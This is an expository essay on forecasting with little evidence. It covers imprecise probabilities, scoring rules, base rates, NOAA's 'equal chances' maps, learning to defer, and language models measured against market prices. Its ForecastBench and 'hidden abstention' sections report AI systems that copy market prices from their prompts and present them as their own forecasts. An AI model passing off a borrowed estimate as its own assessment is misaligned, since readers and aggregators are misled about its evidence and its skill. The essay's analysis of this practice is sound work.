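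Philosophers disagree about whether someone with hardly any evidence should have a single probability. Adam Elga argued that they should in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Someone says the probability that the next object will be toothpaste is "between 10 and 80 percent", and then receives offers of two bets, one after the other. The first bet costs them 10 dollars if the object is toothpaste and pays them 15 if it is not. The second pays them 15 dollars if it is toothpaste and costs them 10 if it is not.

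Taking both bets guarantees a profit of 5 dollars. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of them, because the first is favourable below 60 percent and the second above 40. For the person with the range, each bet is favourable at one end and unfavourable at the other, so they can turn down both without contradicting their beliefs. Elga thinks no sensible person would refuse both.

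A defender of ranges can reply that the person should plan for the two offers together. Elga answers that once the first bet is no longer on offer, the second is the same bet it would have been on its own. If it would have been reasonable to turn down the second bet on its own, it should still be reasonable after the first.

White added a puzzle about a coin. You know nothing about whether a certain statement is true, so your probability for it is the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. A friend who does know paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes the statement on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You see the coin land with the statement facing up. The statement is now true exactly if the coin landed heads, so the two must have the same probability. Either your 50 percent for heads spreads out to the whole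 range, or your range for the statement shrinks to 50 percent. White finds it absurd that seeing a fair coin land should widen your probability for heads in this way, especially as you could have predicted the change before the toss. He takes this as a reason to have given the statement 50 percent from the start.

James Joyce replied to such arguments in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making*, also from 2010. He accepts that the range spreads to the coin, because the outcome of the toss is now tied to a statement you know nothing about. His main complaint about single probabilities is that they contain far more detail than the evidence justifies. For example, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias, and spreads their belief evenly over every possible bias, will give heads 50 percent on the first toss. But they must also hold that the chance of fewer than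 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17 in 101, very slightly higher than the chance of rolling a six with a fair die.

In *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief* (2013), Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is not the same as having a middling probability. If you suspend judgement on ten unrelated statements and give each 50 percent, the probability that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024, yet you may well want to suspend judgement about that too. In *Suspended Judgment*, from the same year, she also distinguishes suspension from merely having no belief. Somebody who has never thought about a question has no belief about the answer, but has not suspended judgement on it. Similarly, a forecasting system that crashes before reading a question has not suspended judgement on it.

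Elga's argument is strongest about action, since anyone who bets or takes precautions needs some way of choosing, and a single number provides one. Joyce's is strongest about evidence, since a probability of 50 percent can rest on a thousand coin tosses or on nothing, and someone who learns only the number cannot tell how readily to change it. A system can therefore act on a single probability and should still tell the reader how little evidence supports it.

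### Scoring a range

A system's range of probabilities might be useful to a scorer, but the Brier loss accepts only one number. The number a system reports therefore depends on its rule for choosing as well as its evidence. With a range from 15 to 35 percent, a system that takes the average reports 25 percent. A system that minimizes its worst-case expected loss reports 35 percent, the end of the range nearer to 50, and would report 50 percent if its range included it.

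Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no score can be strictly proper for ranges of probabilities if it depends only on the reported range and the outcome. A strictly proper score would have to make the honest range at least as good as any other report under every probability in the range, and better under at least one.

1. One has no idea and holds the range from 0 to 100 percent. For honesty to be their best policy, the report "0 to 100" must do at least as well as "exactly 25" when the probability is 25 percent, because 25 is in their range.
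2. The other believes exactly 25 percent. For them, "exactly 25" must do at least as well as "0 to 100" when the probability is 25 percent.
3. So the two reports have the same expected score at 25 percent. The same reasoning works for every other probability.
4. The second forecaster's range contains only one probability, so a strictly proper score must make "exactly 25" better than "0 to 100" at 25 percent. This contradicts step 3.

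Step 3 also rules out most weaker scores. The report "0 to 100" earns one fixed score if the event happens and another if it does not, so its expected score is a straight line when plotted against the probability. By step 3, every forecaster with a precise belief must expect a score on that same line. But Brier and log scores reward honesty only because their curves bend. Singh and colleagues conclude that a score under which honesty merely never hurts must give all reports the same score for a given outcome. (On a yes/no question, the one exception is that it could still penalize a report of exactly 0 or 100 percent that turns out to be wrong.)

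Other researchers had reached similar results between 2012 and 2017. Seidenfeld and co-workers, for example, showed that a score either fails to reward honesty or ranks some imprecise forecasts below more precise ones whatever happens.

Singh and colleagues propose a way round this that involves the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision earns. To act on a range, the decision-maker needs a rule, such as averaging or assuming the worst, and announces it in advance. The forecaster then applies the same rule to their own range when deciding what to report. Under this scheme, the forecaster never expects to earn less by reporting honestly, but may not expect to earn more. For example, if the decision-maker averages the two ends, "15 to 35" and "exactly 25" lead to the same action and the same payment.

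The decision-maker therefore draws the rule at random after receiving the report, and tells the forecaster beforehand only how likely each rule is. Suppose the rule is a weighted average of the two ends of the range, every weighting is equally likely, and the payment follows the Brier loss. A report of "15 to 35" might then count as any number from 15 to 35. A forecaster who holds that range, and who uses the same draw to settle on one probability within it, wants the report to count as that probability. Only the honest range ensures this for every draw. Reporting "exactly 25" would add 0.0033 to their expected loss.

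The weak point is the assumption that the forecaster will let someone else's random draw settle their indecision. A forecaster who always uses the high end of their range would do best to report "exactly 35", and the decision-maker would mistake this for precise knowledge.

### Leaving the reader's belief alone

A reader who learns nothing from a blank keeps their prior. Whether that matters depends on the prior and on the decision they face.

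In the earlier example, the event has a base rate of 10 percent and a market price of 22, and the informed system now withholds its forecast of 25 percent. One reader knows only the base rate, and the other trusts the market. Each will lose 100,000 dollars if the event happens and can pay to prevent the loss. If prevention costs 5,000 dollars, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5 percent, so both readers pay, as they would have with the forecast, and withholding it does no harm. If prevention costs 15,000 dollars, the threshold is 15 percent, so only the reader who trusts the market pays. According to the system's forecast, the other reader has accepted an expected loss of 25,000 dollars to save 15,000.

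A blank does no harm to a decision when the withheld probability would have led the reader to the same choice as their prior. Two readers can agree and still both choose wrongly. If prevention costs 24,000 dollars, neither reader pays for it, but both should if the withheld probability is 25 percent.

Readers with different information will fill in a missing probability differently. If someone says they don't know their chance of living to 80, an actuary would fall back on a life table, and the person's doctor on their medical records. A scorer therefore cannot set a single penalty for leaving the reader's belief unchanged. The informed system's 25 percent is far more useful to the reader who knows only the history than to the one who trusts the market.

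Some readers may not form a prior until they need one. Hudomiet and Willis point out that people asked about their survival have to construct a probability in less than a minute. A reader who finds a blank instead of a probability on an unfamiliar subject is in a similar situation and may well settle on "fifty-fifty".

Replacing the blank with 50 percent would not make the two readers agree either. A reader who took it for a forecast might pay for prevention at all three prices, while one who recognized it as "no idea" would go back to 10 or 22 percent.

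## Base rates as the default

When a system leaves a forecast blank, a scorer can fill in the base rate, as a reader who knows only the history would. If the base rate is 10 percent, a system with no evidence about the particular case would estimate 10 percent anyway, so abstaining doesn't affect its score. With a default of 50 percent, the system would have to submit 10 percent to avoid a large expected loss, and a reader could easily mistake that number for the result of an investigation.

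Using the base rate as the default gives the informed system no reason to abstain, since its forecast of 25 percent is still better than the base rate. Evidence against the event is also worth reporting, because a system that puts the probability at 1 percent would lose 0.0081 by abstaining.

The scorer and the system also need to use the same base rate. If the scorer has counted different cases and enters 20 percent for an abstention, an uninformed system whose estimate is 10 percent can expect a penalty 0.01 lower if it answers. A scorer who wants honest abstentions should therefore publish the default, and how it is calculated, before the system decides whether to answer.

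### Counting past cases

To calculate a base rate, a forecaster chooses a set of similar past cases (the reference class) and a starting date, then divides the number of times the event happened by the number of cases. For example, the question might be whether a strike will close a certain port next year. If the port opened four years ago and has had no strikes, its own record is 0 out of 4 years. The forecaster could also count every port in the country or the world, starting in 1950 or 2015.

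A narrow class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. Suppose strikes close ports of this kind in 20 percent of years, and ports in general in 10 percent. Using the general figure adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected Brier loss. Using the frequency in n independent years from the narrow class adds 0.2 × 0.8/n on average, because the count varies by chance. The two increases are equal when n is 16, so with fewer years the forecaster does better with the general figure. In practice nobody knows the true rates, so the forecaster has to guess how many years are enough. A short time window, like a narrow class, provides examples that are closer to the case but fewer.

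Small counts can also produce a base rate of exactly 0 percent, which under the log score means an infinite penalty if the event happens. Statisticians avoid this by smoothing. One common formula, which follows from a prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed, is

(k + 0.5)/(n + 1),

where k is the number of times the event happened in n cases. This amounts to adding half a strike and half a year without one to the record. The port's 0 out of 4 becomes 0.5/5, or 10 percent. A record of 10 out of 100 becomes 10.4 percent, so the correction matters less as the record grows. Laplace's older formula, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives 17 percent for 0 out of 4. With so few cases, the choice of formula matters about as much as the data.

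Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value*, use the Jeffreys formula as a last resort. For questions about economic data, conflicts, weather and similar subjects, their reference forecast is normally the average of several statistical models. If fewer than two models produce a valid probability, the reference forecast is the smoothed frequency of the event instead. This happened on 20 of 520 questions.

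The formula pulls every estimate towards 50 percent, which is often the wrong direction for rare events. A port with a single strike-free year would get 0.5/2, or 25 percent, although ports in general have strikes in only 10 percent of years. Pulling the estimate towards the general rate makes more sense. Tiwari and colleagues do something similar when they decide how much weight to give each forecaster on a certain type of question. Results from n questions of that type count for n/(n + 50), and results from all questions count for the rest. For a port, this rule would lower the estimate from 10 percent to 9.3 percent after four years without a strike, and to 5 percent after fifty.

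### One season with two base rates

Suppose the question is whether next season will be unusually warm somewhere in the United States. The Climate Prediction Center defines "above normal" as the warmest third of a 30-year reference period, currently 1991 to 2020, so the base rate is 33 percent by construction. But the climate has been warming. Baxter (2016), in *Evaluating CPC's Operational Seasonal Temperature Forecasts*, scored a constant forecast of "above normal" for the whole contiguous United States in every season from 1995 to 2016. The score implies that this forecast was right about 48 percent of the time.

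Both figures are defensible. The 33 percent comes from a long, official record, and the 48 percent comes from more recent experience. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem: an event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the event does not determine which class to use.

Whoever picks the reference class can therefore influence the result without saying anything false. Someone who would lose 100,000 dollars in a warm season, and can prevent the loss for 40,000, should pay if the probability is 48 percent but not if it is 33 percent. The organiser of a forecasting contest can also determine whether abstaining worsens a system's expected score. If the system's own probability is 48 percent, abstaining makes no difference when the default is 48 percent, but worsens its expected score by 0.0215 when the default is 33 percent. Choosing the class after the outcomes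 are known would also be unfair, since nobody in 1995 could have known that the figure for the next two decades would be 48 percent.

### Climatology and skill scores

Weather forecasters call the historical frequencies "climatology" and have long used them as the standard of comparison. Van den Dool explains that forecasters with little skill should move their probabilities towards climatology, because this minimizes their expected error. The usual measure of improvement is

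Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier loss)/(climatology's Brier loss).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does worse than climatology scores below 0. If the scorer replaces blanks with climatology, a system that always abstains scores 0.

In the running example, the informed system has an expected loss of 0.1875 and the base rate has one of 0.21, so the system's skill is about 11 percent. If the reference forecast were 50 percent, with its loss of 0.25, the same system would have a skill of 25 percent. (Market prices can also serve as the reference and are usually harder to beat.)

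A poorly chosen base rate can make a forecaster appear skilful. If warm seasons happen 48 percent of the time, a system that forecasts 48 percent every season has a skill of about 8 percent against a reference of 33 percent. Its forecasts don't distinguish one season from another, and its skill would be zero if the reference were also 48 percent.

### The "equal chances" category

The Climate Prediction Center leaves its "equal chances" (EC) areas white on the map. *Understanding NOAA's monthly and seasonal climate outlooks* attributes the label to missing or competing influences, but forecasters may also use it when they have a weak opinion. In 2012, Van den Dool described a rule under which they coloured an area only if the probability of the favoured class reached 40 percent somewhere within it. If their probability of a warm season peaked at 38 percent, they reported 33 percent for each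 class instead. This rule works like an abstention band around the base rate, and it withholds little information. Replacing probabilities of 40, 33 and 27 percent with equal chances adds about 0.009 to the expected Brier loss, summed over the three classes.

The Center usually evaluates its maps with the Heidke skill score, which counts how often the favoured class turned out to be right. If H is the number of correct grid squares and T the total, the score is

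100 × (H − T/3)/(T − T/3).

Guessing at random scores 0 on average, and a perfect map scores 100. *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, a post on a US government climate blog, describes two ways to handle EC squares: count each as one third of a correct forecast, the average for a random guess, or leave them out. Counting them adds nothing to the score's numerator but increases its denominator, so the score for the whole map equals the score without EC multiplied by the coverage, the share of the map on which forecasters favoured a class.

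The table shows results for 2026 from the Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Seasonal Verifications* and its *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Monthly Verifications*.

| Forecast | Coverage | Score without EC areas | Score with EC areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, May to July | 87 percent | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Rainfall and other precipitation, May to July | 41 percent | 17.2 | 7.1 |
| Temperature, May | 69 percent | 24.1 | 16.6 |
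| Rainfall and other precipitation, May | 20 percent | 54.4 | 10.8 |

For the single month of May, the rainfall forecast has more than twice the score of the temperature forecast when EC areas are excluded. Including them gives rainfall the lower score, because the forecasters favoured a class on only a fifth of the rainfall map.

The choice also affects whether the Center appears to beat a trivial rule. Baxter found that the Center's seasonal temperature forecasts from 1995 to 2016 scored 24.4 on average without EC areas and 13.0 with them. Predicting "above normal" everywhere scored 21.3. The Center did worse than this rule when both were scored over the whole country, since the 24.4 covers only the areas the forecasters chose. The test is harsh in one respect, because the Heidke score ignores the stated probabilities and gives a correct forecast the same credit at 34 percent as at 90 percent.

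The Center's official performance measure excludes EC areas, which gives forecasters a reason to use that label more often. An area with a 40 percent chance of a warm season has an expected score of 10. Adding it to the map raises the score for the whole country but lowers a non-EC average of 24.4. A new area needs a favoured class with a probability of about 50 percent to avoid lowering that average. *Seasonal Verification Part 2* acknowledges that excluding EC areas rewards caution, and that including them rewards favouring a class wherever there is any signal.

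The Center's forecasters seem to have abstained too often, though there is no direct evidence that they did so to protect their score. In 2006 they began to use an objective method for combining their forecasting tools. Baxter found that coverage then rose significantly, while the score without EC areas showed no significant trend, so the added areas were apparently about as predictable as those they already forecast. Baxter recommended dropping EC from the seasonal temperature maps, but the Climate Prediction Center was still using it in August 2026.

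### How people read the white areas

A forecast of "near normal" gives the middle category extra probability, for example 40 percent, with 30 percent for each of the others. EC (equal chances) gives each category a third, so the chance of a season warmer or colder than near normal is two thirds. Someone who mistakes EC for "near normal" may therefore prepare too little for either.

Hartmann, Pagano and colleagues (2002), in *Confidence Builders*, worried about this mistake when the Center still labelled these areas "climatology". They pointed out that the label didn't mean the Center expected normal conditions, or even that it believed the three classes were equally likely. They found that, in areas with this label, 52 percent of temperatures were in the warmest third and 21 percent in the coolest, while 42 percent of precipitation results were in the wettest third and 28 percent in the driest.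 They recommended replacing the label with an open admission, such as "no forecast confidence", so that users would know to look for another method.

Later surveys suggest that most professional users know what the white areas are called. Gerst, Kenney and colleagues, in *Using Visualization Science to Improve Expert and Public Understanding* (2020), found that 89 to 98 percent of users in fields such as emergency management and farming correctly identified white as "equal chances", so at most about one in ten can have read it as "near normal". On the Center's maps for the next one to two weeks, white did mean "near normal" at the time, and only 71 to 77 percent got that right.

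More people misread the areas with no forecast. The maps also showed Canada in white, because the Center doesn't forecast for it. Between 20 and 30 percent of the professional users thought the white meant equal chances or near-normal conditions, as did about two thirds of the general public in a later test. So readers fill in a blank with a base rate or "normal", even when nobody has suggested either. When Gerst and colleagues removed Canada and labelled white as "equal chances" in the legend, the public understood the white areas of the United States significantly better.

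The label "no skill" might work better still. Hartmann and Haas, in *Assessment of Probabilistic Forecasts Using Field Surveys of Resource Management Professionals*, collected 136 responses at a 2005 conference of water specialists. "No skill" seemed to work better than "equal chances", "climatological probabilities" or "not available". People who already used such forecasts answered the survey questions correctly less often than people who didn't. "No skill" would be misleading, though, where forecasters have good evidence that the historical odds apply.

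### When the past is a poor guide

A base rate is only useful if the future resembles the past cases it is drawn from. The IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, warns that if 10 of the past 30 years were "above normal", a trend may put many more than 10 of the next 30 in that category. The forecasters were measuring the late 1990s against 1961 to 1990, which helps to explain why so many of the "climatology" areas turned out warm.

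One remedy is to use more recent data. The Climate Prediction Center moves its reference period forward every ten years, and its forecasters also compare the last 15 years with the current reference period to estimate the trend. Baxter cites a 2012 evaluation in which projecting the average of the last ten years did better than the Center's seasonal temperature forecasts, even with EC areas left out. But Hartmann and colleagues mention a study of Illinois in which five-year averages, though the best predictors overall, had larger errors than 10- or 15-year averages when they were wrong. They add that in some parts of the country, periods almost a century apart have more in common with each other than with the years between them, so discarding old data can remove the most relevant cases.

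Base rates are harder to estimate for events without precedent. In August 2026 the Climate Prediction Center estimated a 69 percent chance that El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, would be stronger that autumn than any since 1950. None of the 76 years from 1950 to 2025 had such an event, so the Jeffreys formula gives 0.5/77, or 0.6 percent. If we instead assume that the climate is stable and that each of the 77 years through 2026 is equally likely to be the strongest, the chance is 1/77, or 1.3 percent. Both figures were reasonable for someone who knew only the history. The forecasters also knew that parts of the eastern Pacific were already more than 3°C warmer than average, and they had computer models of how the ocean and atmosphere would develop.

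To predict how an El Niño of this strength would affect the weather, the forecasters then widened the class to include all strong events and looked closely at the few past cases that most resembled this one. For autumn temperatures, those cases ranged from a cold eastern half of the country to warmth almost from coast to coast, so the forecasters relied mainly on the recent warming trend. For autumn rainfall in the Lower Mississippi Valley, past El Niños suggested a wet season but recent years suggested a dry one, so the forecasters marked the area EC.

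## A market's, crowd's or expert's estimate as the default

Markets and experts can use evidence that a count of past cases leaves out. In the running example, the base rate is 10 percent, but traders have pushed the price to 22 percent, presumably because they know something about this particular event. If the scorer uses that price as the default, a system that abstains benefits from the traders' information.

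Market prices are usually hard to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that searches the news before it forecasts. On 322 actively traded markets, with five forecast dates each, its average Brier loss was 0.126, against 0.111 for the market price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the market's loss, even after adjusting for traders' ability to keep updating. An earlier study found such a group about as accurate as a human crowd, but those people were volunteers who forecast at a single point in time. Traders choose questions they know about and react to the news and to each other.

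Some outside estimates are less reliable. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some areas with serious consequences. Human experts have also lost most of their lead over AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A system that always defers to experts may therefore gain very little, and it would do better to find out which questions experts are better at.

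### Learning to defer

Engineers have long built models that can decline difficult cases. In the standard method, called rejection learning, the model receives a fixed penalty each time it declines. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.3 for declining. If a model has a 60 percent chance of making the right diagnosis, its expected penalty for answering is 0.4, so it declines.

But somebody then has to make the diagnosis, and that person may do worse. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should answer despite its doubts. They therefore replaced the fixed penalty with the other party's own loss, and called the new method learning to defer. The training loss for each case is

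(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (other party's loss),

where s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. The model learns both what to predict and when to defer. If the other party's loss is the same in every case, the method reduces to rejection learning. Madras and colleagues found that it made the combined decisions more accurate and less biased, although they had to simulate the human decision-makers.

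*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that a model minimizes errors by deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Even a model that is 90 percent sure should defer to a doctor who would be right 95 percent of the time. The paper's training method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and rewards the model for choosing it on past cases that the expert got right.

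Training the model first and adding deferral later can be a mistake. A simple model that tries to learn every kind of case may do badly on all of them. If it learns when to defer during training, it can leave one kind of case to the expert and specialize in the rest.

A probability usually can't be marked simply right or wrong, so the comparison uses expected losses. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) considers a system that can keep its own forecast or pay for an expert's. Paying is worthwhile when the expert's expected squared error plus the fee is less than the system's own expected squared error. The system receives only the forecasts it pays for, but each one also helps it judge the other experts and improve its own later forecasts.

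All these methods need a record of how the system and the outside source did on similar questions. The system's stated confidence is a poor substitute. Tiwari and colleagues tried to predict when a language model would beat an outside forecast. Given one model forecast that beat the outside source and one that lost to it, a measure based on past results picked the winning forecast 68 percent of the time. The models' stated confidence picked it 46 to 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

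### Forecasting, searching or deferring

*TimeSeek*, from April 2026, provides evidence on when a system should forecast directly, search first or defer to the market. Ten language models forecast 150 markets on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, without seeing the prices. Each model forecast each market at five points in its life, with and without web search, and the ten models produced 15,000 forecasts in total.

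The table gives the Brier skill of four of the models when they could search, relative to the price at the time. A positive number means the model beat the price.

| Model | Just after opening | Halfway | Just before closing | All five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | −0.136 | −0.829 | −0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.344 | −0.960 | −0.252 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.118 | −0.311 | −0.942 | −0.214 |
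| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.955 | −1.334 | −0.615 |

All ten models did worse than the market price overall, so each would have scored better by always deferring to the price than by always forecasting. But four beat the price just after a market opened, when few people may have traded. Seven beat the price when it was within ten percentage points of 50%, and none did when it was within ten points of 0% or 100%.

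Skill scores exaggerate the failures on near-certain markets. Claude's loss on those markets was 69 percent higher than the market's. If a price of 5 percent is well calibrated, its expected Brier loss is 0.0475, so a loss 69 percent higher would add 0.033. Near 50 percent, where the market's expected loss is about 0.25, Claude's loss was 30 percent lower, which would reduce the loss by 0.075.

Large disagreements with the market followed the same pattern. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points, it beat the price in 81 percent of cases where the price was near 50, but in only 20 percent where the price was near 0 or 100. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on Kalshi markets about whether a company would use a certain word in its next call with investors. GPT-5.1 was given the price and asked to revise it, and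 in 70 of 856 markets its forecast moved to the other side of 50 percent. In those cases, the forecast was closer to the outcome than the price was in 17 of 30 markets priced between 50 and 60 percent, but in only 1 of 14 priced above 70.

Searching helped every model on average, and it helped all ten on economic and sports questions. But on political questions, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without searching (a skill of −0.005) and did far worse when it searched (−0.484).

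*TimeSeek* recommends training a system to choose among the three options but does not test such a system. It reports no margins of error for its results, and the five forecasts for each market are not independent. Anyone who used these results to set a rule, such as "defer when the price is below 10 or above 90 percent", would need to test the rule on new markets.

### The information lost by deferring

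A system that defers to a market withholds any information it has that the market's estimate doesn't reflect. In *TimeSeek*, the sizes of the models' errors correlated only modestly with the sizes of the market's errors (0.19 to 0.41), so the models may have had some useful information even where their forecasts were worse than the market's.

Tiwari and colleagues distinguish a system's replacement advantage from its combination value. The replacement advantage is the outside estimate's average loss minus the system's own, so it is positive if the system would do better than the outside estimate. The combination value is how much the best mixture of the two estimates reduces loss.

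Let g be the outside estimate, f the system's forecast, and y the outcome (1 or 0). A mixture of the forecasts is

h = g + λ(f − g),

where λ is the weight on the system. Deferring corresponds to a weight of 0, and ignoring the outside estimate to a weight of 1. Suppose the market says 22 percent and a system that hasn't seen the price says 37. With a weight of 0.2, the mixture is 25 percent.

The mixture's average Brier loss is

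E[(g − y)²] − 2λE[(f − g)(y − g)] + λ²E[(f − g)²].

This is lowest when the weight is

λ* = E[(f − g)(y − g)] / E[(f − g)²].

The numerator is positive if the system's forecast tends to be above the outside estimate when that estimate is too low, and below it when it is too high. If the opposite is true, the best weight is negative, and the mixture should move away from the system's forecast.

Combining the system's forecast with the outside estimate at the best weight, λ*, reduces the loss by λ*²E[(f − g)²] compared with using the outside estimate alone. Replacing the outside estimate entirely changes the loss from that same baseline by a reduction of (2λ* − 1)E[(f − g)²], which is negative when λ* is below one half. The system should therefore replace the outside estimate only if λ* is above one half, but its forecast is useful in combination whenever λ* is not zero.

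For example, suppose the two forecasts typically differ by 20 points, so E[(f − g)²] is 0.04, and the best weight on the system's forecast is 0.2. The system's own loss is then 0.024 higher than the outside estimate's, so a rule that picks the better source would always defer to the outside estimate. Mixing the two at the best weight would give a loss 0.0016 lower than the outside estimate's.

Tiwari and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 4,974 questions from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and economic and other datasets. They tested four open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. None of the models could search or see the outside forecast. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first corrected the outside forecasts for past calibration errors. The best model alone had a Brier loss of 0.0946, 24.94 percent higher than the corrected outside forecast's 0.0757.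 But a pool of the outside forecast and all four models had a loss of 0.0732, which was 3.35 percent lower than the outside forecast's (95 percent confidence interval, 1.80 to 4.90 percent).

The pool learned separate weights for each source from earlier questions as results accumulated. Its gain was 0.0037 on Manifold, whose users bet with play money, and 0.0048 on the forecasting site INFER. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the gain was only 0.0004, and the confidence interval included zero. The models' combined weight also fell as participation rose, from an average of 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Deferring to a busy market therefore seems to lose little accuracy, at least with models like these.

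Showing the models the outside forecast made each one more accurate but less useful to the pool. On the same questions, their average loss fell from 0.1017 to 0.0979. But their forecasts moved closer to the outside one, from an average of 12.6 points away to 7.2, and the combination value fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Tiwari and colleagues think imitation is a likely cause, though they did not prove it. Staying near the number in the prompt may have kept some of the models' own information out of their forecasts.

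These gains are small and uncertain. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the pool reduced the loss by 0.0023, but the confidence interval included zero. The models also made their forecasts after the events. Tiwari and colleagues tried to ensure that the models hadn't learned the outcomes by using only questions dated at least a month after each model's training data ended, but such dates are not completely reliable.

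Stronger models show a similar pattern. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had a loss of 0.199 when it read company news and the transcript of the previous call. Its loss fell to 0.167 when the prompt also included the market price, and to 0.147 when the prompt told it to start from the price and revise it. The price alone had a loss of 0.140, so deferring to it would still have been better. A mixture of 70 percent price and 30 percent revised forecast had the lowest loss, 0.139, but the improvement is tiny, and the markets came from only 70 company calls. The system in *AIA Forecaster* also did worse than the price on actively traded markets, while a combination of the two beat both.

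### Copying the market on ForecastBench

A system can also defer to a market without disclosing it. ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues' benchmark, gives entrants in its main competition the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues, who run the benchmark at the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts differed from that price by a median of half a percentage point. They called this a shortcut that works because markets are accurate, but one that "reveals little about underlying capabilities."

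In August 2026, Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by doing nothing but copying. ForecastBench converts Brier losses, which it adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

100 × (1 − √loss).

Always saying 50 percent would score 50, and perfect forecasts would score 100. Submitting the price in the prompt would score 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that.

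Dominus also describes the 442 of 527 entries that did significantly worse than the market as losing to the price they were given. But that test used the price on the due date, which is about ten days newer than the one in the prompt. The newer price has a Brier loss of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the older one, so an entry that copied the prompt's price exactly would lose to it and could be one of the 442. The comparison with 70.93 better measures whether an entry added anything to its prompt.

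Bastani and colleagues confirm that the prices are typically ten days old, and point out that models that copy them could do better by looking up current prices. They also kept a separate leaderboard for models that receive no prices and cannot search. Dominus compared the institute's test models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than they would have got by always answering 50 percent. Even with the price in their prompts, these models typically did worse than if they had copied it exactly. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the separate leaderboard, which would make such comparisons harder.

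In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that a system from the company Cassi had overtaken superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) on market questions. The institute found no statistically significant overall difference between the two, and cautioned that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024. It did not discuss copying in the announcement.

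In April, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that copied forecasts don't measure a model's own ability. It suspected that other entrants were looking up live prices. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, it objected that nobody had checked whether the leading systems forecast independently. It also cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

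Copying alone cannot explain Cassi's result. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, both well above the copying score of 70.93. Both also did significantly better than the newer price before correction for multiple comparisons, but neither difference remains significant after correcting for 527 tests. The superforecasters had received market prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Good Judgment's objection is stronger for entries near or below the copying score, because their results indicate little about how they would do on a question without a market.

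### Hidden abstention

When a system abstains by copying the market price, the number may help someone who hasn't seen the price, but that person will credit the system with the traders' estimate. They may also trust the system on a later question that has no market price.

A forecast close to the market price does not prove that the system copied it. The informed system in the running example gives 25 percent when the market price is 22, and with slightly weaker evidence it would have given 22. Because it would have assessed the case and found nothing to add to the price, that forecast would be more informative than one copied without any assessment. Half of ForecastBench's market questions also have prices within five points of 0 or 100, where competent forecasters will often agree closely. An evaluator can distinguish copying from agreement by running the system again without the price.

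Hidden abstention does more damage when a reader or an aggregator treats the copied estimate as a second opinion. Suppose a reader starts from the base rate of 10 percent, or odds of 1:9, and then sees the market's 22 percent. The traders' evidence has multiplied the odds by about 2.5. If a system then copies the 22 percent, and the reader takes this for separate evidence of the same strength, they will multiply the odds by 2.5 again and arrive at 42 percent, when the correct answer is still 22 percent.

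In a crowd, copying gives some people's opinions extra weight. Say ten people forecast an event, and the first puts the probability at 60 percent while the other nine would each say 20. The average is 24 percent if everyone forecasts independently, but it rises to 36 if three of the nine copy the first forecast, because the first person's opinion then counts four times.

Copies can also keep old information in the average. Suppose ten people agree on 22 percent and ten systems copy them. News then moves all ten people to 40 percent. Until the systems update, the crowd's average is only 31. If they update by copying that average, it rises to 35.5, and it takes several more rounds to get close to 40. The crowd also appears to contain twenty forecasters when only ten have any information.

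An average of forecasts counts every copy of a forecast as another forecast, which gives the copied estimate extra weight. A market does not have this problem in the same form, because a trader who agrees with the price leaves it unchanged.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

One remedy is to collect forecasts before people can see what others think. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a period after a question opens, so early forecasters cannot copy it. Their mistakes are then more likely to differ and cancel out in the average.

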